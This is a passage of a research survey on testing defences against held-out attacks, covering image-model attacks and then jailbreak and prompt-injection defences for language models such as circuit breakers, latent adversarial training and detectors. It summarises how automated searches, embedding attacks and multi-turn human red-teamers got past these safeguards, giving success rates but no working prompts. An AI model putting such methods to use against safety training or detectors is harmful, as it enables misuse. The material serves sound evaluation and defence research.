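Evaluators can measure how much optimisation adds to a distortion's effect by running the same distortion with random and with optimised settings. The attacks released by Kang and colleagues include Snow, Fog, JPEG and Pixel, which they modelled on common corruptions. Comparing the Snow attack with the snow images in ImageNet-C would be less informative, because the two programs draw snow differently. When both runs use the same program, any loss of accuracy beyond the random result comes from optimising the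 settings.

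## Keeping held-out attacks out of training and tuning

An attack is held out only if it had no influence on the model before the test. Training on the attack breaks this condition. Designers can also break it without noticing, by choosing settings that score well on the attack or by adding training images that resemble it. The most thorough precaution is to divide the known attacks into families and develop a separate model for each test, leaving out the family that the test uses.

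### Leave-one-threat-out testing

The method adapts an established protocol from domain generalisation, the study of models that must work on data from new sources, as Fomin notes in *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026). Researchers in that field train on all sources but one, test on the one they left out, and repeat this for every source. Leave-one-threat-out testing does the same with families of attacks:

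1. Sort the attacks into families, with closely related attacks in the same family.
2. Set one family aside. Its results must not influence any decision in this round.
3. Choose the training settings. For each candidate setting, train on all but one of the remaining families and measure accuracy on that one. Repeat until each remaining family has had this role.
4. Train a final model on all the remaining families with the best settings.
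5. Test the final model on the family from step 2.
6. Start again with a different family set aside, until every family has served as the test.

If G_j is the family set aside and f_{−j} the model developed without it, the score for the round is

$$S_j=\frac{1}{|G_j|}\sum_{A\in G_j}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\varepsilon_A,f_{-j}).$$

Step 3 uses a second left-out family because the settings that do best against the training attacks may overfit to them. The settings should also be chosen automatically, because a person who has seen the results for warping attacks in one round could use that knowledge when choosing settings in the next.

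Each round produces a different model, so the scores measure the training method rather than any single model. A developer would probably deploy a model trained on all the attack families, which would leave no known attack held out for testing it.

This procedure takes a lot of compute. With four families and ten candidate settings, step 3 takes 60 training runs, one for each setting with each of the six possible pairs of families left out. Step 4 adds four more. At 192 GPU-hours per model, as in the 2019 UAR study, the total would be about 12,300 GPU-hours.

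Most evaluations therefore use a fixed public suite. *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) trains detectors of malicious prompts on three public datasets and tests them on three fixed sets from other public sources, partly to make comparison with earlier work easier. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (2025) divides nine public sources into four for training and five for testing. Nine sources allow 126 such splits, and the paper's result covers only one. AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, is training data in the first paper and held-out test data in the second, so the second paper's test would not be a fair held-out test of a detector built on the first paper's model.

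Another option is for the evaluator to keep one fixed family of attacks secret and run it on submitted models. This stops designers from training on the attacks and, unlike rotation among known attacks, from designing a defence with them in mind. However, the result depends on a single family, and outsiders cannot check whether the attacks are strong or whether people still recognise the images. Each score the evaluator returns also gives designers some information to tune on.

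### Grouping attacks into families

The result of a rotation depends heavily on step 1. Kang and colleagues adapted Elastic from the warping attack StAdv, smoothing neighbouring shifts with a filter instead of penalising large differences between them. Yet Dai and colleagues count the two as separate attack types in MultiRobustBench. If a rotation treated the nine types as nine families, the model tested on Elastic would have been trained on StAdv, and the test would mostly measure whether it could handle a differently smoothed warp.

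Putting the two warps in one family solves this problem, but attacks in different families can still overlap. In the 2021 perceptual tests, the LPIPS attack LPA succeeded on nearly every ImageNet-100 image that L2 or StAdv succeeded on, so a strict evaluator would also remove LPIPS attacks from training in the rounds that test L2 or warping.

A shared origin does not prove that robustness carries over from one attack to another. On MultiRobustBench, the two warps favour different defences, L-infinity training for Elastic and PAT for StAdv. Evaluators can measure the overlap by training one model on attack A and another on attack B, then testing both on B:

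$$t(A\to B)=\frac{\mathrm{Acc}(B,f_A)-\mathrm{Acc}(B,f_0)}{\mathrm{Acc}(B,f_B)-\mathrm{Acc}(B,f_0)}.$$

Here f₀ is an undefended model. If accuracy under attack B is 40% for the model trained on A, 50% for the model trained on B and 5% for the undefended model, then training on A gives 35/45, or 78%, of the benefit of training on B, and the two attacks belong in one family. Measuring this ratio requires a reliable search for B, since a weak attack would inflate all three accuracies.

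Collections of text attacks have the same problem. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tests detectors on twelve families of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a language model's safety training. Three of the twelve are versions of one persuasion attack written by different generators, so holding out one would leave the other two in training. In another family, all the released prompts share the same request and differ mainly in the suffix, so a detector could learn to recognise the request and ignore the suffix. The paper therefore builds a replacement set with 850 different requests, and also tests those requests without the suffix.

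### How settings and checkpoints leak information

Training on a test attack is the easiest kind of contamination to detect. It doesn't always help, as Dai and colleagues found when they added the Elastic attack to PAT's training.

Using the test attacks to choose settings leaves no trace in the training data. For example, Dai and colleagues trained a network with PAT for 200 epochs and saved 40 copies of it, and the worst-case score fell as training went on. A designer who wanted to rank high on the worst-case leaderboard could pick an early copy, but would then have used all 180 attacks to select a network trained on only one type of attack.

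Test images can influence model selection even when the test attacks are held out. Dai and colleagues chose epochs by robust accuracy on the test set, both for their reference models and in their comparisons of network size and extra training data. If they measured that accuracy under the training attack, the choice used no direct information about a held-out attack, but it still favoured models that suit those images. Evaluators therefore need to choose checkpoints using images and attacks that are not part of the final test.

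### Augmentations that resemble the test

Data augmentation, which trains a network on altered copies of images, can prepare the network for a test corruption that designers have excluded from training by name. In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) trained CIFAR-10 networks with several kinds of augmentation, none of which included motion blur, and tested them on motion blur. Geometric augmentations greatly improved accuracy on the blurred images, while colour changes gave no gain. The training program overlaid several altered copies of each image, and shifted copies look blurred when overlaid.

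To measure such resemblance, Mintun and colleagues first describe a transformation t by its average effect on a network's last hidden layer, ĥ:

$$f(t)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\hat h(t(x))-\hat h(x)\big].$$

They then take many random samples a from an augmentation method and find the one closest to the average effect of the corruption c:

$$d=\min_a\big\|f(a)-\mathbb{E}_c[f(c)]\big\|_2.$$

The minimum matters because networks can learn from rare examples. In one test, the training images contained a mixture of impulse noise and motion blur. Error on impulse noise stayed low until almost none of the training images had that noise. An augmentation method may therefore differ greatly from a test corruption on average and still prepare a network well for it.

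Mintun and colleagues calculated this distance for all 512 combinations of nine basic augmentations and trained a network with each. On 12 of the 15 corruptions in CIFAR-10-C, the rank correlation between distance and error was above 0.6, so augmentations closer to the corruption generally gave lower error. Brightness was an exception, possibly because it varies too much between images for this measure to capture. AugMix and two other published methods followed the same general trend.

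They also built new versions of CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C using corruptions far from the original ones by this measure. Augmentation methods designed for robustness did significantly worse on the new versions, although some still beat ordinary training. Part of these methods' success on the original benchmarks therefore seems to come from augmentations that resemble the benchmarks' corruptions.

The study covers only random corruptions, and training on a random corruption that resembles an optimised attack may give little protection from that attack, as noise training showed in PRBench. Adversarial training combined with augmentation is a more likely problem. PixMix mixes patterned pictures into the training photographs, and the Wood, Kaleidoscope and Gabor attacks also lay patterns over the image. If most of the 6 to 8 points of UA2 that PixMix added to L-infinity training came from these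 three attacks, their resemblance to PixMix would probably explain the gain. A similar gain on Elastic and JPEG would suggest broader robustness.

### Choosing the winner among many variants

Even designers who never train on the suite can get a misleading score by testing many methods on it and publishing the best. Statisticians call this adaptive reuse of a test set, and it is a greater problem when the test set contains a few attacks than when it contains thousands of images.

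Suppose a designer tests 20 variants of a defence on 10,000 images, and every variant has a true accuracy of 50%. Each measured accuracy then has a standard error of 0.5 points. The best of 20 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner would appear about 0.9 points better than it is. This gap is probably smaller in practice because all the variants are tested on the same images, and a larger test set would reduce it further.

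Now suppose the variants are equally good on average over all possible attacks, but each one's accuracy varies between attacks with a standard deviation of 2.7 points, roughly the variation implied by the two ResNet-50s on the four new ImageNet-UA attacks. Over eight attacks, the standard error is 2.7/√8, or 0.95 points, and the highest-scoring variant would appear about 1.8 points better than it is. Testing on more images would not reduce this error, since it comes from having only eight attacks.

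The same happens if 20 research groups each try one method and only the most successful group publishes. Hiding the test suite doesn't prevent this if designers can submit unlimited variants. Designers should report how many variants they tried, and evaluators should limit submissions and test the best-scoring variant on an attack family that wasn't used to select it.

### Safeguards in published benchmarks

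The 2019 UAR paper only asked designers not to train on its test attacks. The 2023 version made this a rule for the eight core attacks and left the other eleven for tuning, which removes the main excuse for tuning on the test. But the split is between individual attacks, not families, so a designer can follow the rule and still prepare for much of the test. Among the tuning attacks, Whirlpool moves parts of the image around, as the core attack Elastic does, and Polkadot's circles resemble the polygons in Kaleidoscope, another core attack. Fog is also available for tuning, although scores on it were correlated with scores on two core attacks, Snow and Gabor, in the 2019 experiments.

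MultiRobustBench instead discloses the percentage of its attacks that each model saw in training, in a leaderboard column called "% Attacks Seen". These percentages understate how closely the suite resembles the training attacks. If the column counted every Lp and JPEG attack as related to L2 training, the value for the second-placed model on the average leaderboard would rise from 2.76% to 56%.

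The column also appears to leave out attacks used in tuning. PAT's value is 11.60%, or 21 attacks, which matches the count for unaltered images plus the 20 sizes of LPIPS attack. But PAT's designers also used the LPIPS size of attacks such as StAdv and ReColorAdv to set its CIFAR-10 training limits, so those attacks belong in its knowledge set under the benchmark's own definition. A second column for attacks used in tuning would show this, although it would depend on designers reporting them honestly.

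### A detector trained on two attacks

Kaul, Babar and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Adversarial Detection*, tested a detector that decides whether an image has been attacked rather than what it shows. The detector compares the image's neighbours in a network's feature space before and after its pixel values are rounded to prime numbers. In one experiment, they trained it on FGSM and PGD and tested it on four other attacks. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of Feature Squeezing, an older detector that checks whether smoothing an image changes the network's prediction.

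| Test attack | New detector, held-out test | Feature Squeezing, same test | New detector, main results | Feature Squeezing, main results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlini-Wagner | 97.5 | 90 | 97.0 | 86.0 |
| Square | 93.5 | 94.5 | 97.6 | 88.5 |
| Spatial | 95.5 | 92.5 | 96.8 | 74.4 |
| Patch | 95 | 89.5 | 98.0 | 67.8 |

Kaul and colleagues describe all four attacks as unseen, but Square has the same L-infinity limits (4/255 and 8/255) as FGSM and PGD and differs only in searching with random changes instead of gradients. Carlini-Wagner also changes individual pixels and looks for a small change that causes an error. Only the spatial attack, which rotates and shifts the image, and the patch attack, which alters a square region, clearly introduce new types of distortion, so their results, 95.5% and 95%, are the most relevant.

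The difference of 1 to 3 points between these and the main results may not show how much holding out the attacks lowers accuracy. Feature Squeezing sets its threshold on clean images and trains on no attacks, so changing the training attacks should not affect it. Yet its accuracy on patches is 67.8% in one experiment and 89.5% in the other, so the two experiments must differ in some other way, such as the patch size or the choice of images.

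It is also unclear whether Kaul and colleagues used held-out attacks to tune the detector. Changing the number of neighbours in one part of it from 8 to 10 lowered accuracy from 97.9% to 86.2%. They chose 8 after searching several values but do not name the attacks they used in the search. If the search included spatial or patch attacks, those attacks were not fully held out. All four test attacks targeted only the classifier. Attacks that also tried to evade the detector lowered its accuracy to between 84% and 90%, a larger loss than in any of the held-out tests.

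### Leaving out whole datasets

Fomin's study of malicious prompts shows more clearly how much a careless split can inflate a score. It combines 18 datasets containing about 105,000 prompts, including jailbreaks, harmless prompts and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in emails or other data that a model processes. Its detectors are simple classifiers that take a language model's internal activations as input.

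Fomin compared ordinary cross-validation, which mixes prompts from every dataset into both training and test sets, with leave-one-dataset-out testing, which tests on a dataset excluded from training. The measure is AUC, the probability that a random malicious prompt gets a higher score than a random harmless one. With Llama-3.1-8B, AUC was 0.996 under cross-validation and 0.912 under leave-one-dataset-out testing. Across four language models, AUC fell by 0.080 to 0.165.

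Much of the drop occurs because the detector can recognise where a prompt came from. Six datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only harmless ones, so the source determines the label. A separate classifier identified the source dataset correctly 96.6% of the time. The drop was still 12.5 points on five datasets with a real mixture of both classes. Reweighting the training samples, balancing the classes and several other standard remedies did not eliminate the drop.

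The pooled AUC may exaggerate the loss somewhat, because it compares scores from classifiers trained on different data. One classifier may give higher scores overall, which would put some pairs in the wrong order even if each classifier ranked its own prompts well. Accuracy on a single dataset doesn't involve such comparisons, and it fell too. On six datasets with official test sets, leaving the whole dataset out of training reduced accuracy by 1.2 to 25.4 points.

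Two datasets, Gandalf and Mosscap, use identical system prompts about protecting a password, so Fomin merged them before leaving out one dataset at a time. The remaining datasets still share broad types of attack. When one collection of jailbreaks is left out, others stay in training, so the test measures how well a detector handles a new collection more than a new kind of attack. TaskTracker, an earlier detector, was tested on held-out types of attack, but its training and test prompts came from the same datasets. A stricter test would leave out both the attack type and its sources.

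The study also shows how much tuning on a left-out dataset could distort its result. Reading the activations at a slightly later position in the prompt raised accuracy on one dataset, HarmBench, from 43% to 65%, but lowered it on another, LLMail, from 71% to 29%. Fomin kept one position for all datasets. A designer who chose the position by looking only at HarmBench would have reported a 22-point improvement and missed the 42-point loss on LLMail.

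## Language models: held-out attacks and new attackers

Besides using detectors of malicious prompts, developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and attackers try to get around this training with jailbreaks. Several papers published in 2024 claimed that their defences were robust to attacks not used in training. Other researchers then attacked the finished defences with their own methods, which comes closer to a test of prediction than most of the image experiments.

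### What changes when the input is text

Tests on language models follow the same basic design as tests on images, which is to train against some attacks, test against others, and keep the test attacks out of tuning. But a jailbreak can be any text, so there is no limit on distortion size (ε) and no common scale for matching two attacks. Evaluators instead limit the attacker's access and effort. An attacker may have the model's weights or see only its replies, and may send one message or many.

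Measuring an attack's success is also harder for language models. Researchers can check an image classifier's answer against a label, but they need a grader to judge whether a language model's reply actually fulfills a harmful request. In most studies, the grader is another language model.

Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, standardised this measurement with 510 harmful behaviours, 400 of them in text alone. For a behaviour y, an attack g writes N prompts x₁ to x_N, and the attack success rate (ASR) on model f is

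$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}c\big(f_T(x_i),y\big).$$

Here f_T(x) is the model's reply, cut off after T tokens (pieces of words), and the grader c returns 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails. A low rate is good for the defender. HarmBench's grader counts a clear attempt at the harmful task as a success even if the content is wrong, so a model isn't rated safe just because it is incompetent. With an earlier type of grader, changing T alone changed the rate by up to 30%, so HarmBench fixes T at 512.

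The rate also depends on how many tries count as one attack. If a single try succeeds with probability p and tries are independent, at least one of k tries succeeds with probability

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each try has an independent 5% chance of success, an attacker who makes 20 tries has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. Real tries are not independent, but a determined attacker can still have a high success rate even when the rate per prompt is low.

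Expert humans still routinely outperform automated attacks on language models, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). With image models, by contrast, researchers found that algorithms that need little compute, such as PGD, beat any human at finding adversarial examples. Testing a language model only with algorithms therefore leaves out some of the strongest known attackers, who can also change their method partway through an attack.

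### Adversarial training against one attack

Like the image experiments, HarmBench includes a model adversarially trained against a single attack. The attack is GCG, which uses gradients to search for text, and the training method is called R2D2. Producing one GCG prompt takes 20 minutes on a data-centre GPU, so Mazeika and colleagues kept a pool of 180 prompts instead of starting afresh at every training step. At each of 500 steps, they improved eight of these prompts against the current model, then trained the model to refuse them.

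The table gives success rates in percent on the text behaviours. Zephyr is a similar model without this training. Llama 2's developers had put it through several rounds of red-teaming, in which people try to make a model misbehave.

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG (R2D2's training attack) | 69.5 | 5.5 | 32.5 |
| AutoPrompt | 60.5 | 5.5 | 15.3 |
| AutoDAN | 75.0 | 17.0 | 0.5 |
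| Human-written templates | 66.0 | 13.6 | 0.8 |
| Stochastic Few-Shot | 62.0 | 43.5 | 4.3 |
| PAIR | 58.8 | 48.0 | 9.3 |
| TAP | 66.5 | 60.8 | 9.3 |

R2D2 protects better against some families of attacks than others, as Lp training does on images. Seven of the benchmark's attacks, including GCG and AutoPrompt, optimise text directly, and their average success rate is 2.7% against R2D2 and 63.0% against Zephyr. For the other eight attacks, the averages are 33.6% and 61.3%. TAP, which uses a second language model to write prompts, succeeds almost as often with the defence as without it.

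Which model looks safer also depends on the choice of test attacks. R2D2 is more robust than Llama 2 to the first group, which has an average success rate of 13.8% against Llama 2, but much less robust to the second, which averages 4.6% against Llama 2. A developer who tested only with GCG and its relatives would have picked R2D2, even though it is weaker against the other attacks. Mazeika and colleagues suggest that broad robustness may require training on several different attacks.

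### Defences that train on no particular attack

Latent adversarial training tries to avoid depending on any list of attacks. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, split a network into a first part f and a second part g, and perturb the internal activations that pass between them:

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\;\max_{\|\delta_i\|_p\le\varepsilon}L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big).$$

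Ordinary adversarial training applies δ to the input instead. A perturbed internal state does not have to correspond to any real input, so training on perturbed internal states may cover failures that nobody has an example of yet.

The most relevant test for held-out attacks was on images. Casper and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 and tested it on 18 of the attacks that Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues had released, leaving out FGSM and PGD. They saved many versions of each network and measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs between clean and robust accuracy. Latent training improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training. Most versions given ordinary Lp training became less robust to these attacks.

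The gains on text were smaller. When a classifier that flags descriptions of people being injured was tested on adversarial examples written by humans, the corresponding advantage of latent training was only 1.1%. For text generation, Casper and colleagues measured how well Llama 2 unlearned undesirable text. Latent training helped on one dataset but made no clear difference on the other. They did not test jailbreaks.

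They also chose which layer to perturb by searching for high clean and robust performance. If that search used the held-out attacks, part of the advantage comes from tuning on them. The curves of best trade-offs have a similar weakness for both training methods, because they show only the versions that did best on the test attacks.

Circuit breakers, from Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, also act on internal activations. The method trains on harmful replies instead of on attacks, reasoning that every successful jailbreak must end in one. Let r₀ be the original model's activations and r the new model's. For harmful text x_s and harmless text x_r, the loss is

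$$c_s\,\max\big(0,\cos(r_0(x_s),r(x_s))\big)+c_r\,\|r_0(x_r)-r(x_r)\|_2.$$

The first term pushes the activations for harmful text away from their old direction until they are at right angles to it, so that the model can no longer continue the reply coherently. The second keeps the activations for harmless text where they were. During training, the weight c_s falls by half while c_r rises from almost zero to the same value.

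Zou and colleagues tested the resulting models on HarmBench prompts under nine attacks and with no attack. The average attack success rate fell from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B and from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B. Scores on general benchmarks barely changed, but in a separate test of over-refusal, Llama 3's refusal rate rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. No attack succeeded against Cygnet, a version of Llama 3 with additional controls, except one that changes the model's input embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens. That attack succeeded 7.9% of the time.

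Zou and colleagues describe this as generalisation to unforeseen attacks. The attacks were absent from training, but all used known methods. The designers also chose their settings using fixed attack prompts from HarmBench's validation set, which may have come from some of the same attacks as the final test. When Zou and colleagues trained on one category of harm at a time, protection in the other categories depended largely on how similar they were to the training category.

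Within weeks, *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) re-evaluated the defence with a few simple changes to the embedding attack, which raised the attack's success rate from 9.6% of prompts for Llama 3 and 15.7% for Mistral to 100%. The original search had been too weak, as with several image defences. However, the attack needs the model's weights, so the result does not show what a person using a chat window could do.

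### Human attackers over several turns

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024; not the OODRobustBench group) hired experienced red-teamers to attack four defences built on Llama 3 8B through a chat window, using 240 HarmBench behaviours. The attackers saw only the model's replies and could send as many messages as they liked.

Each behaviour went through the following steps:

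1. One person had up to 30 minutes to get a harmful reply.
2. If the attempt succeeded only in part, a second person started again from scratch.
3. A reviewer checked each claimed success. If the reviewer rejected it, a third person tried, and a second reviewer checked that result.
4. GPT-4o made a final check and could only reject successes, not add any.

Li and colleagues also ran six automated attacks and counted a behaviour as broken if any of them worked. This combined rate corresponds to one minus union accuracy. The table gives rates in percent. DERTA trains a model to refuse even after it has begun a harmful reply. Targeted latent adversarial training, a later version of the method above, aims the perturbations at particular harmful behaviours (*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, 2025).

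| Defence | Automated attacks combined | Human attackers | Average minutes per human success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers | 8.3 | 51.7 | 13.9 |
| Targeted latent adversarial training | 10.0 | 75.4 | 17.3 |
| DERTA | 68.3 | 87.9 | 12.6 |
| Cygnet | 0.0 | 70.4 | 16.5 |

Cygnet's rate of zero comes from Zou and colleagues' own tests, possibly with a different system prompt, so it is not directly comparable with the human rate.

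Automated attacks predicted human success rates very poorly. Two defences with combined automated success rates of 10% or less failed against humans on more than half and on three quarters of the behaviours. Automated attacks predicted the order of the defences better, and the three that Li and colleagues tested both ways ranked the same under human and automated attack. But the algorithms broke 20 behaviours with circuit breakers and 24 with latent training, a difference that could be due to chance, while the human rates differed by almost 24 percentage points. If Cygnet is included, human and automated attacks disagree on the order of one of the six pairs, because humans broke Cygnet more often than circuit breakers alone.

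About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one turn. Zou and colleagues limited their claim to single-turn conversations, so most of these successes fall outside their threat model. The attacks still show that the robustness does not extend to the multi-turn conversations people ordinarily have.

The study has no success rate for human attackers against Llama 3 without a defence, so it cannot show how much protection each defence added. One red-teamer said the model with latent training was only "marginally more difficult to break" than ordinary Llama 3, while another called it stronger than most.

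### Twelve defences attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues re-evaluated twelve published defences against jailbreaks or prompt injections. For each defence, they chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The automated attacks used gradients, reinforcement learning or evolutionary search. In the last two, a language model proposed prompts and received feedback on how well each one worked. The human attacks came from an online competition with more than 500 participants.

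| Defence | Type | Automated attack | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompting | Search | above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | Search | above 95% |
| RPO | Prompting | Reinforcement learning | 98% |
| Circuit breakers | Training | Reinforcement learning | 100% |
| StruQ | Training | Reinforcement learning | every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Training | Search | 96% |
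| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detector | Search | above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | Search | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Hidden check | Reinforcement learning | over 80% accuracy on the attacker's task |
| MELON | Hidden check | Search | 95% |

The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of these defences. MetaSecAlign's rate was 2% on a fixed set of attacks, and the two simplest prompting defences had rates as low as 1% on the same benchmark. Low rates on fixed attacks therefore gave almost no indication of how often an adaptive attacker would succeed. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure and used different benchmarks, so the rows are not a ranking.

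The MELON experiment separates the effect of a better search from the effect of knowing the defence. The search reached a 76% attack success rate without knowing how MELON works, and 95% once the attacker had the paper and the code. Most of the attack's success came from a stronger general search, which any designer could have run before publication.

Humans also found attacks that the algorithms missed. On a selected subset of scenarios and defences, the search succeeded 69% of the time, while the participants collectively succeeded in every case. That comparison favours the humans, because many people took part and only one had to succeed in each case.

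Nasr and colleagues draw a parallel with image models, which have become meaningfully robust only when trained against attacks optimised afresh during training, and only to the kinds of attack used. The results for R2D2, which is not among the twelve defences, fit this account. R2D2 was trained against an attack that kept adapting to the model, and it became robust to that kind of attack but remained vulnerable to TAP.

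The researchers designed or selected these attacks to succeed against existing defences. The results therefore measure resistance to a determined opponent and probably overstate how often a typical new jailbreak would work.

These results also date from October 2025 and cover particular defences on models such as Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Nasr and colleagues report that combining several detectors did not stop their attacks. It is unconfirmed whether newer models, or defences published since, would withstand the same attacks.

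### Budgets, graders and the cost of an attack

A supporter of the defences could reply that the new attackers simply had more resources. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge this. They assume a large amount of computation because they want to know whether a defence can be broken, not how hard it is to break, and they argue that a defence that a GPU cluster can break in a day does not offer security comparable to that of cryptography.

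The reply is weaker against the human study. The average successful attack took less than 18 minutes against each of the four defences, about as long as GCG needs to produce a single prompt. Nasr and colleagues report that GCG also queries the model some 256,000 times for that prompt, far more than a person could in half an hour. The humans' advantages were skill and the freedom to hold a conversation. However, Li and colleagues note that human red-teaming costs orders of magnitude more than automated attacks, so a comparison at equal cost might give a different result.

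Differences in grading cannot explain the gap between the human and automated results either. For automated attacks, GPT-4o and one human reviewer had to agree that a reply was harmful. Human attacks had to pass at least as many checks, and the final GPT-4o filter removed 6% to 12% of the successes that reviewers had approved. Without the filter, the human success rate against circuit breakers would have been about 58% instead of 51.7%.

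Grading is a more serious concern when an automated attack receives the grader's score as feedback, because the attack can learn to fool the grader. Nasr and colleagues warn that model-based graders are also vulnerable to adversarial examples, and they checked their successful attacks by hand.

A defence can also be useful without being unbreakable if it makes attacks more expensive. The human study allows a rough estimate. Suppose that each attempt succeeds with probability p, that a success takes t minutes on average, and that every failure uses the full half hour. The expected time per success is then

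$$t+30\cdot\frac{1-p}{p}.$$

This gives about 42 minutes for circuit breakers, 29 for Cygnet, 27 for latent training and 17 for DERTA. An expert therefore needs about two and a half times as long against circuit breakers as against DERTA. The estimate assumes that attempts are independent and leaves out the extra attackers in the procedure, and every attempt may fail for some behaviours.

An extra 25 minutes may discourage a casual user but not someone determined to get one dangerous answer. Nasr and colleagues similarly consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks as one part of a broader defence. A success rate alone does not measure this benefit, so evaluators should also report the time, queries and expertise each success required, with the same figures for the undefended model.

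### Measuring how fast a defence adapts

If new attacks keep succeeding, a developer can aim to fix each one quickly. *Rapid Response* (2024) introduces a benchmark for this, RapidResponseBench, which gives a defence a few examples of a new jailbreak and then measures how well it blocks further attempts. A held-out test gives no examples, so it measures a different ability, and a model with poor held-out robustness may still adapt well.

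The best-supported method in the paper, Guard Fine-tuning, retrains a separate model that screens for jailbreaks. It substantially lowered the success rate of new jailbreaks, both those similar to the few already observed and those outside their distribution, with a modest rise in refusals of harmless requests. The results depend heavily on proliferation, which automatically generates many similar jailbreaks from the observed ones to give the guard more training data.

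Speed matters as much as the final success rate. Suppose that λ attempts arrive per day, that a share s₀ of them succeed before the fix and s₁ after it, and that the fix takes τ days. Over T days, the expected number of successes is

$$\lambda\big[s_0\tau+s_1(T-\tau)\big].$$

In a hypothetical example, attackers make 100 attempts a day and succeed 60% of the time before a fix and 5% of the time after it. Over 30 days, they succeed 260 times if the fix takes two days, 700 times if it takes ten, and 1,800 times if there is no fix.

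The delay τ includes the time it takes to notice the attack, which a benchmark does not measure if it supplies the examples. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private may use it for a long time before the developer sees an example. Rapid response also works poorly when a single success is enough to cause harm, as with the release of dangerous instructions, and better against misuse that requires many successful attempts.

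Attackers can also adapt to the update. Nasr and colleagues broke several detectors trained on known jailbreaks, but those detectors stayed fixed during the attack. If the detector were retrained after each attack, an attacker would have to search for a new jailbreak each time. A more demanding evaluation would alternate attacks and detector updates over several rounds and record whether each new jailbreak takes longer to find than the last.
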